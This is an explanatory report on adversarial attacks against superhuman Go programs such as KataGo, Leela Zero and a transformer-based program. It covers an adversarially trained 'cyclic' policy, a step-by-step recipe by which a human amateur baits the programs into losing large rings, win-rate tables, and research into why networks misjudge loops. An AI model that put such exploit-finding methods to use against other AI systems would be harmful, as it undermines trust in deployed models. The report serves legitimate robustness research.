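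FAR AI's *Game analysis* goes through a typical win by the cyclic-adversary, with comments by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team. KataGo played Black with the patch and 1,600 visits per move, which should make it far stronger than any human. The adversary played White with 600 visits and was from a slightly earlier stage of training than the final version. The game went as follows:

1. **Opening.** The adversary plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is over 90% before move 10. Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have a large advantage here.
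2. **Bait, from move 20.** In one quarter of the board, the adversary begins to build a group that encloses only a two-by-two square of points. By normal judgement the group is dead, because a space of that shape can't make two eyes. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, so KataGo comes to dominate the centre.
3. **Loop, from move 74.** The adversary starts to use its "dead" stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left. Over more than 100 moves, those stones form an isolated group that loops round and joins itself, while white stones close in around it.
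4. **Last chance, move 189.** KataGo can still save the group and win by a huge margin. There are simple ways to do this, which Pelrine thinks even someone who has played for a few months might find. KataGo plays elsewhere.
5. **Capture.** The group can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way to recover from the loss of so many stones, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

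The loop in this attack typically forms around the bait, so KataGo's group has enemy stones inside and outside it. KataGo usually has plenty of time to save the group by making two eyes, capturing some of the enemy stones or connecting to a safe group. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's strength in the centre helps the adversary, because KataGo often plays elsewhere instead of answering moves in an area where it is already strong.

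Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, the adversary had created a loop or a near-loop with one stone missing. In four, it had a chance to capture the group but let KataGo escape, sometimes because it had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out first by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. Those moves were also normal ways to finish off a game with a large lead, so KataGo may have saved some of these groups without detecting the danger.

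### How the attack developed during training

The cyclic-adversary didn't make loops at first. Wang and colleagues sampled games from throughout its 545 million training steps and found that its early wins followed no consistent plan that a person could recognise.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary was getting KataGo to build a large group with few liberties. The adversary left many stones around this group that KataGo could capture on the next move. It also set up several kos, positions where the players could keep recapturing single stones forever if the rules didn't forbid immediate recapture. KataGo often lost by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to other stones, after which the adversary captured everything. The group only sometimes formed a loop. The attack worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

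One of the weakest KataGo checkpoints held up better against this version of the attack than against earlier ones. It often made unnecessary defensive moves, even when far ahead, and some of them happened to save the large group. Pelrine compares this to how human beginners play when they can't tell whether a group is in danger.

Loops became the main method at around 270 million training steps. The adversary still struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, apparently because KataGo's mistake often came only a move or two before the capture, so search could detect it. Later in training, the adversary learned to build loops that could no longer be saved several moves before the capture, and it began to win consistently against KataGo at high visits.

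### Win rates

The table shows the final cyclic-adversary's results against KataGo's strongest well-tested network. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true win rate.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games won by the adversary | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
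| No search | No | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| 4,096 | No | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | No | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | No | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The adversary trained only against patched versions of KataGo, but at 4,096 visits it did at least as well against the unpatched version, so the patch itself can't have created the weakness.

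The last two results are much less precise because they rest on 50 games each. The fall from 97% to 82% is too large to be chance, but the fall from 82% to 72% could easily be. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues split KataGo's search over 10 parallel threads at a million visits and 1,024 threads at ten million. Using more threads for the same number of visits tends to weaken a program, so the adversary might have won less often against a slower ten-million-visit search with fewer threads. The intervals still leave little doubt that it won more than half the time at the settings tested.

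Searches this large are far beyond normal use. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, while ELF OpenGo beat top professionals with 80,000 visits.

### How much more search helps

It is less clear why the adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more. With more search, KataGo may judge the loops better or form them less often. Its play also differs more from what the adversary predicts, because the adversary models an opponent that doesn't search.

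To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an older version of the adversary. Pelrine identified the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and the team reran KataGo on those positions with more search. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. The adversary's predictions played no part in this test, so more search itself helps KataGo find winning moves in these positions. Ten hand-picked positions are too few to estimate precisely how much it helps.

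The adversary partly made up for this by learning to set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of the older version's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 of the final version's wins at ten million. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 in the second. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a way out. It chose a losing move in all five.

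More search makes the attack harder, but a practical amount doesn't stop it. KataGo's estimates during the games show that it usually detects the danger several moves too late.

### Confidence until just before the capture

In most of the games that KataGo lost, its estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the loop. Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with the actual results and averaged the error over many games. For most of the game, the error was far above its normal level in self-play, and it came close to that level only in the last 40 to 50 moves. The capture had often happened by then, since games tend to continue long after it.

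Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth first. In another game analysed by FAR AI, KataGo had 4,096 visits per move and was fighting over a ko. These were its estimates in the last 25 moves before the capture:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the loop on move 273 and won by 140.5 points. Its own estimates had been less extreme and changed more slowly.

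This overconfidence also makes the flaw hard to notice in use. Many players rely on KataGo to analyse their games, and a player who trusted its estimates would usually see nothing wrong until it was too late to save the group.

### Why the wins don't come from better play

The adversaries' losses to a novice suggested that they are not strong players. The pass-adversary was especially weak. FAR AI's *Human games* records that the novice, Tony Wang, beat it by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a 361-point board.

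The cyclic-adversary's games against KataGo also suggest that it isn't simply the better player, since a better player would be unlikely to lose by such large margins. It is usually far behind until the capture and wins by a large margin if the capture succeeds. If the capture fails, it has given away most of the board. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* shows 18 sample games against KataGo at 4,096 or ten million visits. The adversary won 14 of them by between 47.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other four by between 127.5 and 282.5.

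Extra search doesn't help the cyclic-adversary much, although Go programs normally get stronger the more they search. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and going beyond 600 didn't help and may have hurt. When Wang and colleagues tested it on smaller boards, it won only on those of at least 12 by 12, the same sizes on which it built loops.

The exploit takes some skill to carry out. The simple scripts that sometimes beat the unpatched network had almost no success against the patched one, even when it played without search. The adversary has to build the bait, keep the surrounding stones alive and finish the encirclement while KataGo still has time to respond. It does this better than a typical 17-kyu player could, but it plays the rest of the game badly.

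### Against other Go programs

Wang and colleagues also tried the cyclic-adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They gave Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. With these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, roughly where KataGo becomes superhuman.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. With so few wins, the true rates could be from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo.

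These results are poor compared with those against KataGo, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and a novice of around 17 kyu should have practically no chance. The wins are therefore good evidence that the other programs share at least some of KataGo's weakness.

The results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are weaker evidence of how serious that weakness is, because the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent and so planned for replies that those programs often didn't make. An attack can lose most of its effect even between KataGo checkpoints. An adversary trained against Leela Zero might win far more often, and so might a human who understood the idea and could adjust when the program played something unexpected.

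## Can a person carry out the exploit without a computer?

A strong enough player can carry out the exploit without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the cyclic adversary's game records and then beat KataGo and Leela Zero with no computer help during the games. Other players have since used the exploit to beat several programs without computer help.

### How strong Pelrine is

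Pelrine is a very good amateur. Beginners at Go hold kyu ranks, which count down to 1 as they improve, and stronger amateurs hold dan ranks, which count up from 1. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on LessWrong, puts him at 6 dan, based on his record in the American Go Association's database. The post compares this to an international master in chess, well short of a professional. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. His rank is roughly twenty above that of the adversary whose games he studied, which played at about 17 kyu.

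A 6-dan amateur has no realistic chance of beating these programs by playing normally.

### His results

| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on the KGS server | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
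| JBXKata005 | Bot given 3, 5 and 9 extra stones | Won at every handicap |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, and its operators had no connection with the researchers. Fourteen wins in 15 games is a win rate of 93%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to almost 100%. The attack can also work at 100,000 visits, but the wins at that level are single examples, too few to estimate how often it succeeds. The KataGo network in that game was a new one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and FAR AI expected it to be at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against.

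In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move. Wang and colleagues note that a professional who received nine stones would beat any opponent, human or program, virtually every time. JBXKata005 received nine and still lost, because losing one huge group outweighed the head start.

Pelrine also did far better against Leela Zero than the adversary, which won only 6% of its games. The comparison is rough, since Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move against the adversary but 4,096 in most of Pelrine's games. Still, the result fits the suspicion that the adversary did badly partly because it was predicting a different program's moves.

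### What the player has to do

Wang and colleagues describe Pelrine's method in three steps, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* has a similar recipe for readers who already play well. Combining the two gives the following:

1. Build a small group inside an area that the program controls. It can have barely enough space to live, or the player can start from stones that look dead. This takes ordinary knowledge of which shapes survive.
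2. Get the program to surround the group with a ring of its own stones. It helps to know what a strong player would want to do next. In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring.
3. Surround the ring loosely. The outer stones don't need two eyes, but they have to keep the ring from connecting to a safe group, and they need enough liberties that the program can't rescue the ring by capturing them. The player must be able to spot weak links and judge which ones matter.
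4. Start filling the ring's liberties. A normal count may show that the player is losing the race to capture, but the program tends to play elsewhere. Some of its moves are threats that need an answer and many are not, and the player has to tell them apart.
5. Keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine's only loss to JBXKata005 in the 15 even games came from falling short here. He captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

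The attack takes most of a game. These are the approximate points at which Pelrine completed each stage in four of his wins:

| Opponent | Inner group or outline of the ring in place | Ring surrounded | Ring captured or beyond saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 189 |
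| JBXKata005, nine stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

His play didn't have to be perfect. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had many defects at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones. Against Leela Zero, he took a risk at move 95 by starting the encirclement instead of making a safe connection. In the even game against JBXKata005, the bot's ring still had several liberties when it became impossible to save, and the bot resigned only when he captured the ring at move 237.

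Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", according to Mezha.Media. According to the LessWrong post, its readers probably couldn't carry it out. Both assessments seem fair, because the plan can be described in a paragraph, but steps 3 and 4 involve keeping stones connected and counting liberties against a program that is excellent at ordinary tactics. It is unclear how weak a player could be and still succeed.

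### Other players and other programs

Wang and colleagues report that people outside the team have carried out the attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have repeated the attack against several versions of KataGo with a nine-stone handicap.

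The same user had published test positions containing rings, and KataGo, FineArt and Golaxy (another strong Chinese program) all misjudged them. Wu tried similar positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them. Test positions are weaker evidence than games, because an attacker still has to reach such a position against an opponent who is trying to win. People have since reached such positions in games against FineArt. The evidence for Golaxy and MiniGo is limited to test positions.

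### By hand against networks trained to resist

KataGo's developers added positions with rings to its training in response to the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries that beat the retrained networks. Pelrine again tried to copy the attacks from the game records, playing against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which the team estimates to be superhuman at only 64 visits per move.

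One new adversary builds a larger, oblong ring. Pelrine beat KataGo with the same kind of ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He had to make the inner group big, but not so big that KataGo invaded it or the ring connected to KataGo's other stones. He also gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties.

Another version of the ring attack took him more than 20 attempts, even though he carefully reproduced the adversary's unusual shapes and KataGo had only 512 visits. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search the follow-up moves against the ring. The adversary doesn't seem to need a dual-purpose move. Tseng and colleagues suggest that it may be using subtle blind spots that are easier to find with access to the network, or that they missed part of its strategy.

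A third attack, which doesn't involve a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones in a way that brings a dead group back to life. Pelrine managed it when KataGo had one visit per move, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. KataGo has to search that part of the board enough to choose the losing move, but not enough to find what happens next. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary can balance KataGo's search across the board more precisely than a person can. The ring attack is easier to scale up by hand because it works better the less KataGo searches near the ring, and because the player can make the losing move come earlier.

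Pelrine found it easiest to beat an experimental program by Tseng and colleagues, which had a different kind of network and was not trained on ring positions. It used 65,536 visits per move and had won two of its three games against professionals.

The extra training therefore made the exploit harder for Pelrine to carry out by hand, at least in some forms, but not impossible. On KGS, he had needed far fewer than 20 attempts per win.

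### How the world's best player prepared

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul in July 2026. He had a two-stone handicap, and he appears to have won without the ring attack.

The conditions favoured him in other ways too. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reported that Shin had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during his turns. The Korean newspaper 경향신문, in *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*, reported that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. It could still search a reported 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

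Lantz's *go lives* describes a two-stone handicap as roughly one extra move at the start. Broadcasters valued the advantage at about 18.5 points. Before the organisers approached him, Shin had never won a practice game with two stones and had never lost one with three. A Korea Baduk Association official quoted in 박's *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까* said that other professionals can't hold out against KataGo with three stones and sometimes lose with four.

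The Korea Times reported that Shin studied KataGo for months, although after the first game he said he had prepared for a month. He hadn't played the exact system used in the match, but he had practised against programs of similar strength and had begun to win more often. To suit this opponent, he planned to avoid fighting and try to protect his lead. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he put his chances below 10% if the game turned into a fight and at 60% to 70% if he could reach the endgame.

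KataGo's second move of the first game was an approach that people rarely play. Shin told Son, a reporter at Korea JoongAng Daily, that the move may have lost KataGo about a point but made all his preparation useless. Shin resigned after 245 moves. In the second game, he followed a long, memorised opening sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. He won by 4.5 points, and took the third game by 11.5 with quiet, territorial play.

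The scores are the best evidence that he didn't use the ring attack. Someone using it is usually far behind until the capture and then wins by a lot. Shin started each game about 18.5 points ahead and lost ground in all three:

| Game | Estimated lead at the start | Margin at the end | Ground lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 points | 28.8 points behind when he resigned (estimate) | About 47 points |
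| 2 | 18.5 points | Won by 4.5 | 14 points |
| 3 | 18.5 points | Won by 11.5 | 7 points |

His estimated chance of winning the third game never fell below 95%. These results fit a player who is weaker than KataGo but strong enough to keep part of a head start. Before the match, he had also said that players could lure programs into mistakes in AlphaGo's time but now had to match them in skill. This evidence doesn't replace a move-by-move check for rings, but a win by the usual ring attack would look very different.

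羊城晚报 identifies the opening sequence of the second game as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, while International Business Times calls it the AlphaGo joseki (a joseki is a standard sequence of moves). Early versions of KataGo were known to misplay the Flying Dagger, and its developers fixed this by adding positions from it to the training. But the press accounts credit Shin with playing the sequence accurately and don't describe a blunder by KataGo.

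Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap, and three games are too few to show that he could. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine handicap stones. The programs and conditions differed, and by 2026 KataGo had trained on ring positions for over three years, so Shin's match doesn't show whether the exploit would still have worked.

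### Ke Jie's advice

A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, reportedly said in a livestream that the way to beat a Go program is to play like a fool. His remarks appear in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a self-published article hosted on a Chinese news site, so the wording may not be exact. According to the article, he said that people can now use a bug to beat the best programs without being stronger than them, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug at the time.

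Ke also mentioned that researchers had first used a very weak program to beat a strong one, which sounds like the work on KataGo. The article cites no games or program versions to support the claim about today's best programs. His claim about AlphaGo is untested but plausible, because many related programs share the flaw.

"Playing like a fool" describes how the moves look, but the foolish-looking stones still have to form an encirclement that holds.

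### What the computer contributed

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues say they know of nobody who had exploited either of its flaws before they did. Someone may have captured a ring by accident in an online game, but if so, it didn't become a known way to win.

People had found other weaknesses in Go programs, including the Flying Dagger and ladders, a basic chasing tactic that the programs used to misread. Tony Wang said that developers had since fixed both in top programs such as KataGo. Players could also look for a game that a bot had lost and replay its key moves. He believed the ring attack was the first exploit to beat top programs consistently, even when they used substantial search, without repeating a specific sequence of moves.

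People likely missed it for several reasons. Large rings are so rare that one in a professional game usually makes the news in the Go world, according to Wu. A player also has to keep making bad-looking moves for a hundred moves or more before learning whether the idea works. And KataGo's estimates would have made the plan look like it was failing.

Training did not discourage the adversary in this way, because it rewarded any way of winning and started with weak versions of KataGo, against which clumsy attacks sometimes worked. One of the researchers, Michael Dennis, had already devised a board position that gave KataGo trouble, and this inspired the project. Through training, the adversary learned to reach such positions from an empty board against an opponent playing to win.

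Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about who deserves credit for Pelrine's wins. One objected to saying that humans had beaten KataGo, because the strategy came from an expensive training run. The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and nobody says the computer won. The commenter answered that querying a simulated Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a trick would be a borderline case.

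The bigger concern for someone defending a program is that the search for an exploit, which takes the most computation, only has to happen once. Pelrine needed only the adversary's game records to then beat programs whose networks he never consulted. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could likewise develop an exploit on a public program and use it against a private one.

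## Why does a superhuman program miss a danger that a beginner sees?

The ring attack takes a strong amateur to carry out but very little skill to stop. The defender can capture the enemy group inside the ring, because that group has few liberties and can't gain more. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur who took over from the program early enough would almost always find a correct move.

They turn this into a standard called human robustness. The test involves an observer who knows how the game will go and can hand any decision to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without the observer's knowledge, would consistently and deliberately do much better. "Deliberately" excludes beginners who may remove the bait by accident when they rush to capture stones that are already dead. They lose this protection when they learn that the capture is unnecessary.

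Researchers have blamed how the network counts liberties, the rarity of rings in training, the network's design, and self-play. These explanations overlap, and more than one could be true.

### Counting liberties around a loop

The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked is a convolutional neural network. In each layer, the network computes new values for every point on the board from the values at that point and the eight points around it. Wu compares this to a game of telephone, because information from further away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers.

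He suggests that training led the network to pass liberty counts along a group. Each stone would take the count from its east neighbour, add its own liberties and pass the total west, and do the same in the other direction. A stone could then find the group's total by adding the counts from each side to its own liberties. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a loop the counts can keep going round and include the same liberties again.

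Take a ring of eight stones around one empty point:

```
1 2 3
8 . 4
7 6 5
```

Suppose the ring has three liberties: the centre, one point outside stone 1 and one point outside stone 3. The centre touches four stones, so credit it to stone 6 alone to avoid counting it more than once. If $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties credited to stone $i$, the count at that stone after the messages have moved $t$ steps is

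$$E_i(t) = \ell_i + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\ell_{i-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\ell_{i+k}.$$

In a ring, the numbering wraps round, so stone 1 follows stone 8. Now cut the ring between stones 8 and 1 and straighten it into a row, with the same liberties credited to the same stones. Beyond the ends of the row there is nothing to add. Stone 4 would get these counts:

| Steps the messages have moved | Row of eight | Ring of eight |
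|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 16 | 3 | 12 |
| 24 | 3 | 18 |

The count for the row settles on the correct number, while the count for the ring keeps growing. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of where each liberty came from or which part of the ring it had already counted. Wu expects such tracking to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity.

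KataGo has no trouble with rings as small as this one, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and rings around a single eye are extremely common in training. It has trouble with large rings. If a ring has 30 stones with evenly spread liberties, and messages move one stone per layer, the liberty count after 40 layers would be about 2.7 times too high. That would make a ring in serious danger look safe, which is consistent with how KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late.

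The best evidence that loops matter is Wu's report that the error usually disappears if he edits the position to break the loop but keeps the inner group surrounded. It doesn't seem to matter whether the ring's liberties are on the outside or shared with the inner group. Wu was replying to a LessWrong commenter who doubted his explanation because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it.

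Wang and colleagues made similar edits, such as changing the colour of one stone or moving it by one point. They chose edits that left the best move and every group's chances of survival unchanged and altered the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still judged the closed and open rings very differently.

These edits show that the loop causes the error, but not that the network miscounts liberties. The error could also come from a rule of thumb about eyes. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that an eye is usually false, meaning it won't help the group survive, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a loop, two eyes that look false can both be real, because the stones around them connect through the rest of the loop. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon. A network that relied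 on the rule would misjudge this shape even if it counted liberties correctly.

The network can also misjudge a ring with one stone missing. A count passed only between touching stones couldn't cross the gap, but the network might treat stones as connected if the opponent can't easily separate them. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that a convolutional network had seen too few examples of loops, even if some details were wrong.

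### Differences inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given position. Each main layer of the version they attacked has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. They compared the activations for positions that contained a closed ring with those for almost identical positions in which the ring was open.

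Opening the ring left the activations at layer 25 fairly similar, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a comparison, on the unchanged ring position, between the attacked network and a later version trained on such positions. Training on rings therefore changed these channels in much the same way as opening the ring did.

Two checks support the link between these channels and loops. When the ring was safe for other reasons, the channels still differed, but less strongly. When the ring was already open and the edit made no difference to it, the channels showed nothing unusual.

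Wang and colleagues don't claim that layer 26 causes the error. They compared nine versions of KataGo, including two trained on ring positions, and those two began to differ clearly from the others at around layers 16 to 22. A late difference fits Wu's explanation, since messages need many layers to travel round a large ring. But the difference extends across the whole board, which doesn't look like a count stored only on the ring's stones. Parts of KataGo's network combine information from the whole board in a single layer, which might spread the effect.

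The analysis used only a few pairs of positions and didn't test the effect of changing these channels directly. The channels respond to loops, but it is unclear whether they store a liberty count, a judgement about safety or something else.

### Why ordinary training leaves the error in place

Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, so a counting method that fails only on these rings works in almost every game. Replacing it with a more complicated method would bring little benefit in training and might use capacity that would help more elsewhere.

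Rings probably appeared in far fewer than 0.1% (56,600) of KataGo's 56.6 million training games. KataGo's developers later started at most a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from positions that already contained rings. Wu reports that the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. He infers that rings had been far rarer before this change in training, too rare for the network to learn a method that works in general.

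Self-play probably makes the shortage worse, because both sides make the same misjudgement. If the network rates a ring as safe, the opponent, which uses the same network, will rarely attack it. The game can then end without showing that the ring was in danger. An opponent trained separately doesn't have this reason to leave the ring alone.

More self-play doesn't necessarily help either. Tseng and colleagues tracked two networks throughout ordinary training and found that vulnerability to ring attacks appeared early and increased as the networks became stronger. One possible reason is that weaker versions, like the early KataGo checkpoint that made unnecessary defensive moves, sometimes save a ring without detecting the threat.

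A person who learns to count each liberty once can apply the rule to a loop they have never seen. Wu says in Go Magic that a two-headed dragon can confuse people at first, but they usually grasp the idea after an explanation and a few examples. Networks seem to need many more variations. Races to capture can differ in shared and outside liberties, eye sizes and kos, and sometimes involve three or four groups. Even a network that has learned most of these cases can fail on an unfamiliar combination.

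### Replacing the convolutional network

The programs known to share the flaw all used convolutional networks, although this is only probable for the closed programs FineArt and Golaxy. To test whether this design was responsible, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead. It divides the board into patches of two by two points. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every patch draw information directly from any other, without the information having to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

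The researchers kept KataGo's input features, output layers and general training method. The program learned only from self-play games by transformer networks, so it couldn't have copied the flaw from a convolutional program. They started with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 layers and finally 16. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days.

With 32,768 visits per move, the program's estimated rating was 3,863 Elo, just below 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached by then. With 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3,974. A version that split its search over 64 threads played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and reached ninth place on the server.

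*Vision transformer*, a page by the same team, describes three games its transformer-based program played against Go professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, but lost its first game against Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after going wrong in the Flying Dagger opening. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid that opening. KataGo had trained on extra positions that corrected its play in this opening, but the transformer hadn't, so the loss is a separate example of a weakness that survives ordinary self-play.

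The cyclic-adversary still worked against the transformer, especially after further training:

| Adversary | Transformer's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic-adversary, no further training | 512 | 2.5% |
| Cyclic-adversary trained further against the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 2.5% win rate, like the original adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, suggests a shared weakness. The further training took 409 GPU-days and produced a version that builds small groups inside the ring and fills much of the surrounding board with stones.

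The transformer's 16 layers might be too few to evaluate a large ring, so Tseng and colleagues tested it on smaller boards, where this limit should matter less. Their adversary still beat it on 13 by 13 boards, and they constructed an 11 by 11 position with a ring that it misjudged even with 512 visits. They conclude that adding a few more layers probably wouldn't help, though a much deeper network might.

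A 10-block convolutional network, trained under similar settings for 121 GPU-days, was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer. The adversary trained to beat the transformer also did well against this network, so its strategy doesn't depend on a flaw found only in transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests the transformer may be slightly more resistant.

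This experiment shows that a Go network can misjudge rings even without convolutional layers. It doesn't disprove Wu's account of what happens inside KataGo, and he had said before the experiment that a transformer might or might not share the weakness. But his explanation relies on information passing between neighbouring points, whereas a transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. The transformer may have learned a different shortcut that also fails on rings.

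### A mixed network with fewer losses

A network's design can still affect how badly it misjudges rings. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu (not KataGo's creator) and colleagues introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They compared a ten-block ResTNet containing three transformer blocks with a network of ten convolutional blocks.

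Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players on the Go server Tygem. Ju and colleagues tested them against the original cyclic-adversary, using 24 openings from published games, each with a ring already on the board. Each network played 720 games, 30 from each opening.

| Test | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the adversary's attack succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |
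| Mean squared error in judging rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Accuracy on ladders | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The mean squared error measures how well a network predicts which side will own points at the end of the game. Predictions range from −1 for White to +1 for Black, so a fully confident prediction for the wrong side gives a squared error of 4. If the correct answer is always −1 or +1, a network that always predicted 0, meaning complete uncertainty, would score 1. ResTNet's 1.07 is therefore much better than 2.58, but no better than predicting 0 every time.

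In the ladder test, the networks had to predict whether stones could escape a ladder, which may run across the whole board. ResTNet did better, which suggests that its transformer blocks help it connect distant parts of a position, not just recognise rings.

ResTNet's improvement does not necessarily contradict the transformer's failure, because the two experiments tested different things. Ju and colleagues also found that on 9 by 9 boards, the best mixed network won 60.8% of games against a set of KataGo opponents, compared with 54.6% for a convolutional network and 39.85% for one with only transformer blocks. They suggest that convolutional blocks are useful for local patterns and transformer blocks for connections across the board. A network with only one type may therefore lose some of the benefit.

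The results show that ResTNet is less vulnerable to a particular attack, but not that it is safe from ring attacks in general. The adversary had trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues didn't train it further to look for weaknesses in ResTNet. Against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, the original adversary won only 2.5% of games, but further training made a similar attack succeed in most games. The ResTNet games also started with rings already in place, so they didn't test whether ResTNet would let an opponent build one from an empty board.

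### What self-play can and can't correct

After finding the flaw in a transformer, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause, though they didn't rule out a problem with deep learning more generally. A program that always faces an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may explore too little and keep a flawed method of judging groups.

One might expect a program that has played a skilled opponent millions of times to see the danger. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. One such form is fictitious play, described by Brown in 1951, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, the share of each move eventually approaches one third.

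A program that learns only to beat its latest strategy can end up repeating the same strategies. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but the program never becomes harder to exploit. Balduzzi and colleagues studied this problem in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), and Wang and colleagues cite it to support the claim that self-play may not converge in non-transitive games.

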